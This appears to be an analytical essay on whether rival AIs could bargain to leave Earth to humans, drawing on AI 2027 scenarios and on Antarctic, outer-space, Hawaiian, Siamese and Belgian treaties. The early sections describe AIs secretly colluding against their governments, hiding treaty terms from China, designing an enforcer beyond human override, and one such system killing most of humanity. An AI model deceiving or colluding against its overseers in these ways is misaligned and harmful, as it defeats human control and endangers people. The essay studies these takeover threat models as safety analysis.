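By the spring of 2028, tamper-resistant devices can confirm that a server is not training a new AI, and the cables are reconnected. Consensus-1 starts running on the first of the new chips. By the end of the year it runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. The three AIs are fairly certain that they have built the division of space into Consensus-1's goals.

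Elara-3 tells the White House everything, and officials decide that the deal is the only way forward. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments about an arms control treaty and leave out the rest. In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project's site, the author explains that the public knows of the plan to build Consensus-1 as a way of enforcing arms control. The only humans who know that it will also enforce the division of space are at the highest levels of the US government. In the following decades, Agent-4 and Deep-2 leave for the stars. Elara-3 helps to overthrow the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments, which realise too late that their own AIs have betrayed them.

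The author writes in a note that the deal could plausibly either hold or collapse, and that he finds it hard to tell which is more likely. If it had collapsed, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have tried to take over and a world war would have followed. He chose the branch in which it holds largely because it was easier to model. The peaceful ending is therefore weak evidence that such deals would last, even for someone who trusts his judgement on everything leading up to it.

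He was also surprised that his scenario ended so much like *AI 2027*. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He took the idea of Consensus-1 from the earlier work, so he cannot say whether the similarity reflects something real about the situation or his own lack of imagination, and the two scenarios should not count as independent support for each other.

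### When no AI at the table wants people alive

*AI 2027*'s other ending also has a Consensus-1. In this branch OpenBrain decides to keep racing, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Meanwhile each warns its own country's military about the other country's weapons, and both countries give their AIs control of more and more of their armed forces.

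In 2029, after long negotiations, the American and Chinese governments agree to end the arms race by replacing both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help America, China and everyone else flourish. The two AIs propose this plan and design the successor and its hardware together. America and China then replace their chips under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 is actually built on a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs. Neither AI wanted to fight the other, and once Consensus-1 replaces them, it has no rival.

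For some months people are better off than ever. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends, and the Dow Jones index passes one million. Early investors in the special economic zones, where the robots build their factories, become trillionaires. By early 2030 the robots have filled these zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 easily gets permission to expand into areas where people live. It builds around them for about three months. In mid-2030 it decides that people are too much of an obstacle and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors. It spreads through the solar system only after that. According to a footnote, if Agent-4 had regarded Earth as special, Consensus-1 could have preserved the planet and taken its materials from Mercury and the asteroids.

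The story describes no open seizure of property before the killings, and by then investors had grown enormously rich. Several months of good treatment reassured most people, but Consensus-1 was waiting only to improve its odds.

In both endings of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 settles the rivalry between the AIs without war or cheating. People survive in one ending because Safer-4 wanted them to and bargained on their behalf, but neither AI in the other ending wanted this. As a joint enforcer, Consensus-1 makes its designers' promises to each other credible, but it is indifferent to anything they did not build into it. It also removes one reason to hope that several AIs would be safer for humans than one, because a joint enforcer that controls most of the world's chips need not fear a damaging fight with a rival over Earth.

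### Who is given Earth

DeepCent-2 concedes Earth to Safer-4, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 concede it to Elara-3. No AI promises Earth to humans in either deal, and the departing AIs don't mind what the recipient does with it. If Safer-4 had wanted to pave the planet over, DeepCent-2 would not have objected, and Consensus-1 would have had no breach to punish. People's safety afterwards depends on the loyalty of the AI that received Earth.

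In *AI 2027*, Safer-4 is loyal first to an Oversight Committee of perhaps ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President. The public is only vaguely aware of the committee. According to an appendix, the committee could plausibly return its power to Congress and the voters or keep it indefinitely. Most people would therefore keep their homes and savings only as long as the committee allowed it, and the committee itself depends on an AI. The deal with DeepCent-2 settles who gets space and Earth, but not how ownership is divided among humans. *AI 2027* lists the allocation of property rights in space among the decisions the government would still have to make.

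China's position was fairly similar to America's. Each government relied on its own AI to represent it and had seen a good deal of evidence that its AI was trustworthy. The American AI was trustworthy, but the Chinese AI betrayed its government in exchange for a few per cent of space. China had even signed a treaty, but the AIs had designed the enforcer to uphold a different agreement from the one China had read. They therefore broke no promise to each other when they brought the Chinese government down. Signing a treaty does little for a government unless it can check that the enforcer will enforce the same text.

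The US government knew the terms of both deals, and in the 2026 scenario the White House weighed the risks before going along. A few Americans therefore gave something like consent on behalf of everyone else in the world, who didn't know that three-quarters of space was being negotiated.

### Doubts about the bargain and its enforcer

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, disputes the premise that an AI loyal to humans would exist to receive Earth. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he calls the race ending the only realistic path in AI 2027 and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. A reader of the 2026 scenario similarly doubts that Elara-3 would turn out so well. The author replies that he is more optimistic about this than most of his colleagues. If Elara-3 is misaligned too, the bargain becomes the one in the race ending.

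Other critics doubt that the AIs could strike the deal at all. Gatlen's long response to *AI 2027* concentrates on the race ending. If Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, he asks, how could DeepCent-2 tell that Agent-5 was not slipping something into their joint successor? DeepCent-2 would want extra compensation for the risk, perhaps more than Agent-5 would give. He also thinks merging two AIs' goals would be very hard, since a model's goals are tangled up with everything else in it. He sees about a 90 per cent chance that accurately extracting and transplanting Agent-5's values would take more than a year.

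Gatlen's alternative is a kind of Russian roulette in which the two AIs agree to delete one of them at random. Suppose a fight would destroy both AIs half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40 per cent of the time and leave DeepCent-2 in control 10 per cent of the time. If the agreement gave Agent-5 an 80 per cent chance of surviving and DeepCent-2 a 20 per cent chance, each would double its chance of winning. But he sees no third party that could make the loser comply. Humans would also gain little from this contract, since it would leave a single AI with no rival.

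His objection about merging goals is weaker against the slowdown ending, where Consensus-1 only has to carry out a treaty. *AI 2027* argues in its appendix that anyone who can align a superintelligence to its makers' instructions can also align it to a treaty. The objection about checking applies to both endings. DeepCent-2 would have to check that the system it designed with the stronger Safer-4 had no hidden loyalty to America. If a superintelligence could fail at that, human inspectors would be very unlikely to find what the AIs had agreed to hide from them.

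One reader of the 2026 scenario asks why Agent-4 and Deep-2 would reveal their hidden weapons, and why other countries would sign a treaty with suspicious terms. The author answers that the two AIs meant to strike at once if they couldn't reach a deal, so they would lose little by giving a warning. He agrees that other countries would be suspicious, but says their alternatives would be war or American superintelligence, and every AI advising them would urge them to sign. The second answer is plausible and rather bleak, because it means an observer could learn nothing from most governments' signatures about whether the treaty was good for them.

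Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a broader objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He thinks the story lets the leading AI, and then Consensus-1, gain enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's defences lag behind. If defences improved too, Consensus-1 might still have to bargain with humans. But humans would need more than secure computer networks and protection against disease, because by 2030 a country that wanted to hold out would face the combined robot forces of America and China.

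The 2026 scenario also drew the criticism that humans would not stay in charge of the enforcer. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site argues that as Consensus-1 took over running the planet, the officials overseeing it would become unable to audit its decisions and would merely ratify them. Eventually, the commenter says, it might treat their interference as a threat to stability and show them a simulation of control. But the commenter assumes that humans write the treaty Consensus-1 enforces. In the scenario the AIs write it, so most governments never have control.

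Even the American government, which knows the real terms, could not be fully in charge. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent-2 has reason to trust Consensus-1 only because no later order, even from the White House, can override the treaty. The AIs could perhaps have given humans a veto over changes to the terms that protect Earth, but nobody in either scenario asks for one. The group itself now favours a deal made by people. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group recommended an international agreement, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

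## Antarctica and outer space: rivals renounce places where nobody lived

During the Cold War, rival states twice agreed not to claim a place. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that barred new claims to Antarctica. In 1967 the two superpowers and dozens of other countries agreed that no nation could claim the Moon or anywhere else in outer space. Both treaties are still in force. Agreements like these, in which rivals refrain from claiming ownership or sovereignty over a place, are called non-appropriation regimes, and the rules for the deep seabed are a third example. The two treaties are the most encouraging precedent for rival AI systems renouncing claims to Earth, because the states that signed them had no common government and the rivals among them deeply distrusted each other.

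### How the Antarctic Treaty freezes claims

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and had made none of their own, but each reserved the right to make one.

Under Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961), a country that signs does not renounce any claim, or any basis for a future claim, and does not have to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a country does in Antarctica can support a claim, and no country may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023), the United States and Russia still maintain their "basis of claim".

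The second part matters most. Previously, each new station strengthened its owner's case for sovereignty, which gave rivals a reason to build stations too. Under the treaty, extra stations give a country no greater legal right to the land, so the parties could stop racing without settling who owned what. But the old claims would revive if the treaty ended, and a country that already had stations there would be in a stronger position in practice.

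A freeze on claims like the one in Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty might be easier for AIs to accept than a full renunciation, but it would give humans less. AIs that adopted those terms for Earth would promise not to enlarge their claims, but they would keep any claims they already had and would not have to recognise that humans owned anything.

Article VII of the Antarctic Treaty lets each country with a vote under the treaty appoint its own nationals as observers. They may enter any station or installation at any time, and they may inspect ships and aircraft wherever they load or unload. Countries may also observe from the air, and each must tell the others in advance about its expeditions and any military personnel it sends. Inspection is easy to carry out because the rivals do the checking themselves and need no permission.

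The Antarctic Treaty's provisions for punishing violations are weak. Each party promises only to make "appropriate efforts" to stop violations, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every country involved agrees. If a country broke the treaty, the others would decide how to respond.

### Why the superpowers accepted it

American officials thought Antarctica was worth very little. Boggs (1957) circulated a draft policy in *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* which said that the continent had little or no present economic value, though new knowledge or technology could change this. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that President Eisenhower doubted the United States would need permanent stations there and that his defence secretary complained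 about the expense.

Despite Antarctica's low value, the council adopted a policy at that same meeting of announcing a claim after the International Geophysical Year, a cooperative research programme that ran until the end of 1958. The Soviet Union made a claim unattractive, because it had built stations in the sector Australia claimed and seemed likely to stay. Boggs's draft favoured a claim but conceded that it might not make the Soviets leave and could provoke them into making their own. An attached State Department paper considered a joint administration by the United States and the seven claimants. It predicted that the Soviets would respond by claiming territory and would keep their people there regardless. It also said that they might build a military base and that boundaries on the ice would be hard to police.

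American intelligence thought the Soviet Union was in a similar position. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* (1958) counted five Soviet bases, with a sixth on the way, but found no sign of military interest beyond the possible uses of scientific data. It judged that the Soviets would rather reserve all their rights than claim a particular area, which would limit where they could work. It expected them to refuse anything less than equal status and to ignore any regime set up without them. But they would probably come to a conference if the United States had made no claim.

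So if the United States had made a claim, it would probably have lost the treaty and still been unable to remove Soviet scientists from the land. Each superpower might have liked to have Antarctica to itself, but the realistic choice was whether every country would expand its claims or none would. In 1958 Eisenhower invited the other eleven countries to negotiate. Moore (2009) writes in *A 'sort' of self-denial* that, to get the treaty, the United States gave up a formal claim to sovereignty, which many of its officials had considered the more important objective.

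Antarctica also had no inhabitants to displace. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* traces the American refusal to recognise polar claims to 1924, when the stated reason was that nobody could actively settle the land. In 1957 the State Department considered a United Nations trusteeship for Antarctica. The UN had created the trusteeship system mainly for the development of peoples, but officials noted that nothing in the UN charter ruled out applying it to an uninhabited place.

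### The rule for outer space

Eisenhower proposed in 1960 that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty should apply to space. The U.S. Department of State's introduction to the Outer Space Treaty describes both treaties as attempts to prevent "a new form of colonial competition". For several years the Soviet Union refused to discuss space separately from American missile bases abroad, but it dropped this condition after the two countries agreed in 1963 to limit nuclear tests.

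The Outer Space Treaty goes further than the Antarctic Treaty's freeze on claims. Article II bars any nation from appropriating any part of space, whether by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Unlike in Antarctica, there were no old claims to preserve. *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty* (Dembling and Arons, 1967) notes that lawyers had debated the legal significance of an early Soviet probe hitting the Moon with a Soviet flag aboard, but the Soviet government never based a claim on it.

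Inspection rights are weaker in space than in Antarctica. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty opens stations and vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, but only on a basis of reciprocity and after reasonable advance notice. It does not cover satellites in orbit, which the Americans relied on watching from the ground. They had supported a 1963 UN resolution against nuclear weapons in space despite its lack of verification provisions because they thought their own tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

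As with Antarctica, the states gave up little by making the promise. A UN committee had concluded in 1959 that people were unlikely to settle celestial bodies or exploit them extensively in the near future. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, reports a popular view that the treaty was easy to sign because putting weapons in space was hard and launching them from Earth was cheaper. Many scholars think the superpowers would never have signed if the technology had been ready. The historian finds this view too dismissive, since lawyers and developing countries had been pressing for such rules for years. But the historian also notes that two days before the signing, the Soviet military successfully tested a weapon designed to deliver a nuclear warhead from a partial orbit.

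Both treaties have lasted about sixty years, but for most of that time hardly anyone could have made money from Antarctic land or the Moon, which makes their survival less impressive. A party can also leave the space treaty by giving a year's notice.

Breaches have been small enough that protest seemed a sufficient response. In a declaration recorded in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Colombia claims as its territory a segment of the geostationary orbit, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the ground. Germany replied that this could have no effect on Colombia's obligations under Article II. Colombia cannot keep anyone's satellites out of its segment, so the dispute has little practical effect. Neither treaty has been tested by a powerful country that wanted a valuable place and could hold it.

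### Using what nobody may own

The space treaty bans appropriation of celestial bodies, but Article I allows all states to use them. Under Article VIII, whoever owns a machine on Earth still owns it on the Moon. A company could therefore own a mine on an asteroid but not the asteroid itself. The treaty does not specify who owns the ore.

A 2015 American law lets US citizens own and sell resources they extract from asteroids and other celestial bodies, while disclaiming any American sovereignty over the bodies themselves. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where crews own the fish they catch even though nobody owns the water. The comparison is reasonable for a few tonnes of ice, but it is weaker for a company that mines an entire asteroid, because the company would take all of it without ever claiming it.

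*How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches how to prepare for advanced AI, calls the American position very permissive and says it is unclear which private uses of space would violate the treaty. According to *The Province of All Mankind*, in the years after 1967 both superpowers were already insisting on their right to exploit the Moon's resources, and the stricter Moon Treaty of 1979 failed because of the resulting conflict with poorer countries.

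A promise not to own Earth would have the same gap, because an AI could keep it while pumping out groundwater, taking minerals or leasing farmland for 99 years at a time. To protect the people who live here, the AIs would also have to limit what they use.

Another gap in the treaty is that only states are parties to it, so an AI acting on its own behalf would have promised nothing. Article VI makes each state responsible for supervising what its companies do in space, but the state answerable for an AI might be unable to control it.

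### Forethought's case for limiting claims in space

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the rules for space could soon matter a great deal. It predicts that if AI takes over most research, a century of technological progress will happen in less than ten years, possibly including robots that mine the solar system at a profit. A country or company that got there first could turn a short technological lead into permanent dominance without attacking anyone, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. The paper compares this to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours, and remains powerful largely because of that land.

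The potential gains in space are much larger. A country that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would have about 2,200 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Latecomers would also have to climb out of Earth's gravity to challenge it.

Whoever first claimed and settled another star system might keep it indefinitely. The paper estimates that less than a minute of the Sun's output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99 per cent of the speed of light. It suggests that defending a star system would be easier than attacking one, partly because a cloud of dust would destroy anything that arrived at such speeds. The paper reports no known standard treatment of whether defence is easier, and it acknowledges that popular accounts usually assume the attacker has the advantage.

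It suggests several ways to limit such claims. Governments could ban owning or using space resources, require UN approval, or establish a norm against taking them. The limits could start only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. Missions beyond the solar system could require broad international agreement. A ban would not physically stop a grab for resources, but other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if the grab clearly broke international law.

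Forethought wants these rules early, partly because it expected major new space agreements by around 2027 and the last one has hardly changed in nearly sixty years. It also wants them early because nobody yet knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, since the two are equal on average but the guarantee carries no risk. This gives both sides a motive to sign early, but once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to share what it promised. Forethought hopes that AI could make such agreements binding.

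Its proposals are mainly about states and companies, and they are hard to reconcile with a bargain in which AIs take space and humans keep Earth. A ban on claiming space would give an ambitious AI less reason to leave Earth alone. But if claims are allowed, the AIs that expand fastest could soon be strong enough to ignore their promises about Earth.

*How to Make the Future Better* proposes making commitments explicitly temporary where people do not yet know the right rule, including for the use of space resources. That makes sense for space, but a promise to leave Earth alone should not expire, because when it did, humans would have to renegotiate with AIs far stronger than the ones that first agreed.

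### What carries over to Earth

Some features of the two treaties would suit rival AIs. They could adopt the rule that presence creates no rights, so that no factory or garrison on Earth would count towards a claim to own the planet. They could also let each other's inspectors in at any time. But Antarctic inspectors look for things like bases and weapons, and similar inspections would be less help against an AI that was quietly buying up companies. The AIs could also share the superpowers' main motive, since each might prefer that neither of them held Earth than that its rival did.

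A rule against new claims is simple where nobody lives and few people want anything. Earth has about eight billion residents, with governments, homes and debts. The AIs would first have to accept an enormous number of existing titles, many of them disputed and some changing hands every day. They would also have to decide whether the rule covered purchases. If it did, AIs could hardly do business with humans, and if it did not, they might lawfully end up owning most of the planet.

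Earth would also be extremely valuable to the AIs when they made the promise, since their industry would still be there. The superpowers, by contrast, gave up places that contributed almost nothing to their strength.

The states that signed the Antarctic and outer space treaties were protecting themselves from each other. If the Soviet Union had seized the sector claimed by Australia, Australia would have lost its claim and the United States would have faced a hostile base, so both had their own reasons to respond. An AI that evicted farmers from a valley would harm the farmers, but it would harm a rival AI only if the valley made the first AI stronger. The rival might therefore resist a large seizure early on, when land and factories could decide the race between them, and ignore the same seizure later. If each AI took a valley, neither would gain an advantage over the other. Rival powers'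 promises about Hawaii, Siam and Belgium are closer to this case because people lived there.

The people affected by the treaties also had unequal power over them. In his 1958 *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, Eisenhower hoped for the support of the nations directly concerned and of all other peoples, but only the first group negotiated. A country that joins the Antarctic Treaty after the original signatories can vote only while it does substantial research there. The voting countries can amend the treaty unanimously, and any other party that doesn't ratify the amendment within two years is treated as having withdrawn. This does little harm when the people without a vote live on other continents. If AIs held the votes in a similar treaty about Earth, they could agree to open the planet to themselves, and humans would have to accept the change or leave the treaty.

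The space treaty is better in this respect, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it. Developing countries also helped shape its text, which calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". But the superpowers still asserted their right to the Moon's resources. Humans could likewise join an agreement with AIs, and even write some of it, and still find that the stronger parties decided what it meant.

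The AI proposal also reverses the pattern of these treaties, in which the superpowers kept the inhabited territory they held and left empty places unclaimed. The AIs would divide up space and leave Earth alone. In *AI 2027*, this would begin with a breach of the Outer Space Treaty, since Safer-4 takes most of space on behalf of the United States. The treaties left the balance of power between the superpowers roughly unchanged, but dividing space would make the AIs steadily stronger relative to the people they had promised to leave alone.

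The same growth would make the promise easier to keep. In 1959 the superpowers gave up Antarctica, which is nearly a tenth of Earth's land. AIs that had already built their industry elsewhere would be giving up a far smaller share of what was available.

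## Hawaii, Siam and Belgium: rivals' promises about inhabited land

Rival powers have promised to hold back from inhabited countries as well as from empty places such as Antarctica and the Moon. In the nineteenth century, Britain and France promised each other never to take Hawaii, and later to keep their armies out of the centre of Siam, now Thailand. Five European powers also guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium. All three countries had governments, farms and ports that a larger power could have used.

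Britain and France kept their promise not to take Hawaii, but the United States, which had not signed it, annexed the islands. Siam kept its capital but lost territory on both sides. Belgium's neutrality was guaranteed for 75 years before one guarantor invaded it and another went to war on its behalf.

### Hawaii and the country that did not sign

In 1839 a French naval captain forced Hawaii's king, Kamehameha III, to tolerate Catholics and pay $20,000 as a guarantee of good conduct. The king sent envoys to the United States and Europe to seek recognition. While they were away, a British captain seized the islands without orders, and a British admiral gave them back five months later. On 28 November 1843 Britain and France signed a declaration, reprinted in the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28*. Each country promised to treat the islands as an independent state and never to take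 possession of any part of them, whether directly, as a protectorate or in any other form.

Britain and France made this promise to each other, and UK Parliament's *Declaration of Great Britain and France* lists no other parties. Neither Hawaii, which had asked for recognition, nor the United States signed it. The United States recognised Hawaii separately, in a note of July 1844 quoted in *Mr. Buchanan to Mr. Ten Eyck, August 28, 1848*.

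The declaration ruled out possession but not other forms of coercion. In 1849 a French admiral made ten demands of the king, and French forces dismantled his fort and took his yacht. In *Mr. G. P. Judd and Mr. James J. Jarves to Mr. Clayton*, two Hawaiian envoys then asked the United States to join Britain and France in an arrangement to keep Hawaii neutral in all wars. If Hawaii quarrelled with one of the three powers, the other two would settle the matter. This would have been much better for Hawaii than the existing agreement, but it was never adopted.

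At the end of 1850, France sent a new commissioner in a warship with the same ten demands. According to Alexander's *The Uncompleted Treaty of Annexation of 1854*, the king asked the British consul-general for protection. The consul-general reluctantly admitted that the 1843 declaration barred Britain from accepting a protectorate, so the king turned to the United States. His ministers gave the American commissioner a sealed deed ceding the kingdom in an emergency, and for two days the marshal kept watch in the fort with the Hawaiian and American flags sewn together, ready to hoist. The British consul-general found out and told the French commissioner, who withdrew his most offensive demands. The American government later had the deed returned.

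Hawaii probably got more protection from that envelope than from the declaration. Still, the consul-general's answer is the best evidence that the promise itself had some force, because a British official was turning down a protectorate that the islands' own king had offered. (Accepting would also have meant a quarrel with France, so it isn't conclusive.)

For a while the two powers also tried to keep others out. In 1853 their representatives jointly protested against any plan to annex the islands to a foreign power. In 1854 the king, tired of threats, negotiated for Hawaii to join the United States as a state, and a French admiral warned him that giving up sovereignty would cause difficulties with France and England. The crown prince kept finding reasons for delay, and the two sides never completed the treaty.

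But neither Britain nor France had promised to stop anyone else from taking the islands, and neither tried. Andrade (1990), in *Great Britain and the Hawaiian Revolution and Republic, 1893-1898*, thinks American trade and missionary work had already made American absorption of the islands inevitable. An American declaration of 1854 that guaranteed Hawaiian independence made the islands a protectorate in practice, and a trade treaty of 1875 tied them more closely to the United States. In January 1893 a group of mostly American residents overthrew Queen Liliʻuokalani, and American marines landed in Honolulu. She appealed to Queen Victoria, who recommended her "to the protection of the Almighty". When Liliʻuokalani's envoy reached London the following year, the foreign secretary refused to see him.

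In 1897 the German ambassador suggested that if the Americans annexed Hawaii, Britain and Germany should jointly ask for a share in running it, or for an American withdrawal from Samoa. The British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, declined. Even this proposal would have compensated the other powers, not the Hawaiians. An annexation treaty failed in the US Senate, as Teaching American History's *The Annexation of Hawaii* recounts, so President McKinley had Congress annex the islands by joint resolution in 1898. The British Foreign Office recognised the annexation, though it remarked that nobody had officially notified it.

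Britain and France gave up little in the declaration, since each mainly wanted to keep the other out. A naval seizure would have been obvious once the news arrived, but the text set no penalty for it. Hawaiians benefited from the declaration but were not parties to it. Britain and France kept their word for 55 years. It is hard to say how much the promise contributed, because for most of that time the United States, which had made itself the islands' guarantor, would have objected to either of them taking Hawaii. The United States was also a possible conqueror, and the declaration did not bind it.

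A promise between today's strongest AIs could fail in the same way if somebody later built another AI. To protect Earth, the AIs would have to stay away themselves and keep new AIs out, which would require watching everyone who might build one, including humans.

### Siam, where the promise covered the centre

Siam lay between British Burma and French Indochina. In July 1893 French gunboats sailed up the river to Bangkok, and France demanded all the Siamese land east of the Mekong. *The Anglo-French Declaration of January 1896 and the Independence of Siam* (Jeshurun, 1970) shows from diplomatic archives that Britain had already decided to let France have most of that land. But Britain threatened war to keep France out of two further provinces, Siem Reap and Battambang, which it thought too close to Bangkok. Britain had nearly all of Siam's foreign trade, and it did not want a French tariff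 wall around that trade or a French army next to its Indian empire.

In late 1892 the Siamese offered not to give up any territory without British approval if Britain would protect them. Britain refused, and from 1893 it tried to get France to join it in guaranteeing Siam. In 1895, to have something to trade, it sent 130 Gurkha soldiers to occupy Mong Sing, a town on the upper Mekong in a district that France claimed.

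The two governments signed their declaration on 15 January 1896 without consulting Siam. The American ambassador in Paris sent the text home in *Mr. Eustis to Mr. Olney*. Each government promised not to move armed forces into the basin of the Menam, the river that runs through Bangkok, or into some neighbouring river basins, "without the consent of the other". Each also promised not to seek privileges there that the other could not share, or make a deal allowing a third power to do what they had both renounced. They could still act together in the area if they thought it necessary to uphold Siam's independence.

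Siam had no say in this. The text openly allowed the two powers to revise the terms together, so both could have marched into Bangkok if each had consented to the other's doing so.

A few years earlier, British officials had argued about whether to accept the Mekong as a boundary with the French empire. Salisbury was willing, because a boundary would at least commit the French not to cross it. The government of India objected that it would also imply the French were free to advance as far as the river, and the boundary of 1896 turned out to have both effects.

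Salisbury's predecessor, Lord Kimberley, had wanted a guarantee of the entire kingdom, though he noted that this would inconveniently include Malay states "which some day, we may want to take". Salisbury proposed protecting only the central valley, because British commerce depended on it. He later conceded that the Siamese might think he had abandoned the rest to France, but the French would not let him change the terms. So he published a despatch that month, *The Marquess of Salisbury to the Marquess of Dufferin and Ava*, in which he insisted that Siam's title to its other territory was as good as its title to the valley.

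The Siamese legation in London soon tested this assurance. It advertised in English newspapers for Englishmen to work as Siamese commissioners in the east, near the French possessions, and the Foreign Office immediately told it that Britain would not allow this. Less than ten days after signing the declaration, Salisbury also opened talks to secure British interests in the Malay Peninsula. The talks led to a secret convention in 1897, under which Siam could cede nothing there without British approval.

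By 1902 Siam's financial adviser was campaigning for Britain, France, Germany and Russia to guarantee the whole kingdom. Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, preferred to deal with France, and he asked the viceroy of India, whose government had lent the adviser to Siam, to restrain him. The resulting *Declaration between the United Kingdom and France concerning Siam* (UK Treaty Series, 1905) confirmed the promise about the central basin and recognised French influence east of it and British influence west of it. The two governments disclaimed "all idea of annexing any Siamese territory" and in the same sentence gave each other liberty of action in their own spheres.

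In 1907 Siam ceded Battambang, Siem Reap and Sisophon to France in a treaty printed in the Directory and Chronicle (1911). In 1909 it transferred its rights over four Malay states to Britain. According to *The Anglo Siamese Negotiations 1900 1909*, Britain in return gave up its separate legal jurisdiction over British subjects in Siam, cancelled the secret convention and lent Siam £4 million at 4 per cent for a railway.

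No army had entered the basin, and the Siamese had signed both treaties. Jeshurun points out that France properly negotiated for the land it acquired in 1907, and that the Malay offer came from Siam's own American adviser. But after 1904 Siam could no longer use either power against the other in the outer provinces, which must have weakened its position. Siam's borderlands became less safe as relations between the two rivals improved. In 1893 Britain had been ready to fight over Battambang and Siem Reap, but in 1904 it wanted France's friendship and conceded the same provinces to the French sphere.

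Siam is the best evidence that rivals can renounce something they want, because the central basin, unlike Antarctica, was valuable. Britain gave up little by promising not to send in its army, since it already had the trade. France gave up more, but it had gained the land east of the Mekong and now got Mong Sing. Foreign merchants and diplomats in Bangkok would have noticed an invading army at once. A senior British official later said that the declaration did not oblige the two powers to defend Siam even inside the basin, so all that deterred either power from invading was the other's likely reaction.

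Jeshurun credits the 1896 declaration, more than the 1904 agreement, with securing Siam's future. Rivalry clearly produced the promise, but after 1904 the two powers were on good terms and could have divided the centre as well. They might have refrained because of the promise, or because the centre was already open to their trade and would have been expensive to conquer.

### Belgium and its guarantors

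Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, after centuries in which larger powers had used its territory as a battleground. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia met in London to settle its future. Fuehr, a writer sympathetic to Germany, describes the informal talks at which they considered whether to accept Belgian independence. Under Article 7 of the 1839 treaty, which *Primary Documents* reprints, Belgium became an independent and perpetually neutral state. It had to stay neutral towards all other states, which meant giving up alliances, and in return the five powers guaranteed the arrangement. Unlike Hawaii and Siam, Belgium signed, although the great powers had largely dictated the terms.

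When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain was not sure that either would respect the 1839 guarantee of Belgian neutrality. That August it signed a new treaty with each of them, promising that if one violated Belgian neutrality, Britain would join the other in defending Belgium. Under the French version in The London Gazette, Britain would take no part in the general operations of the war. Neither side invaded Belgium, and the treaties expired a year after the peace, leaving only the 1839 guarantee in force.

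Britain promised less in 1870 than in 1839, but the new promise was easier to believe. It named the war, the possible offenders and what Britain would do, and it limited the cost to Britain of doing it. A guarantee deters an invader who cares only about gains and losses when

pL > g,

where g is what the invader gains by crossing the protected country, L is what it loses if the guarantor fights, and p is the chance, in the invader's opinion, that the guarantor will. If the shortcut is worth 10 and British entry would cost the invader 40, it holds back once it thinks Britain is more than 25 per cent likely to fight. The treaties of 1870 raised p. The shortcut was also less tempting then, because the two armies could reach each other across their common border.

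By 1914 France had fortified that border, and Germany wanted to defeat France quickly before Russia could mobilise fully. This made the route through Belgium far more valuable. German planners also expected to win before Britain's small army could matter much, which lowered L. If g is 50 and L is still 40, a guarantee won't deter even an invader who is certain the guarantor will fight. Germany demanded passage, Belgium refused, and German troops crossed the border on 4 August. Britain demanded that they withdraw and was at war with Germany by midnight.

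The German chancellor complained that Britain was going to war over a scrap of paper, and The National Archives still catalogues the treaty as *Treaty of London ('Scrap of Paper treaty') 19 April 1839*. But Britain had other reasons to fight. It had long tried to keep any strong rival from controlling the coast opposite its own, and it did not want Germany to crush France. Two days before the invasion, the cabinet had promised to protect the French coast against the German fleet. The attack on Belgium helped win over hesitant ministers and much of the public, so the treaty probably affected how quickly Britain entered the war and how united it was. It is much harder to say whether Britain would have stayed out without the treaty.

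The powers had guaranteed Luxembourg's neutrality in 1867, and Germany occupied it two days before invading Belgium, but Britain did not go to war over it. British governments read that guarantee as collective, meaning that no single power had to act if the others did not. Britain also had less strategic interest in Luxembourg than in Belgium, because Luxembourg has no coast. Since both the legal duty and the strategic interest were weaker, we cannot tell from this case which mattered more.

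The guarantors gave up little by keeping the promise for most of the 75 years, but in 1914 Germany's generals believed that keeping it would put them at a serious military disadvantage. Everyone noticed the breach immediately. Britain punished Germany for it and suffered enormous losses, but Germany occupied most of Belgium for four years before Belgium regained its independence. Similarly, an AI guarantor might punish a rival for seizing Earth, but too late to save the people living there.

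The wording of 1870 may be more useful to humans than that of 1839. If an AI promised to defend Earth forever against everyone, its rivals might doubt such a large promise. It could more credibly promise to side against whichever of two named rivals first moved onto Earth during a particular conflict. However, somebody would have to negotiate a new guarantee before each conflict. Britain could do this in 1870 because both belligerents feared driving it to the other side.

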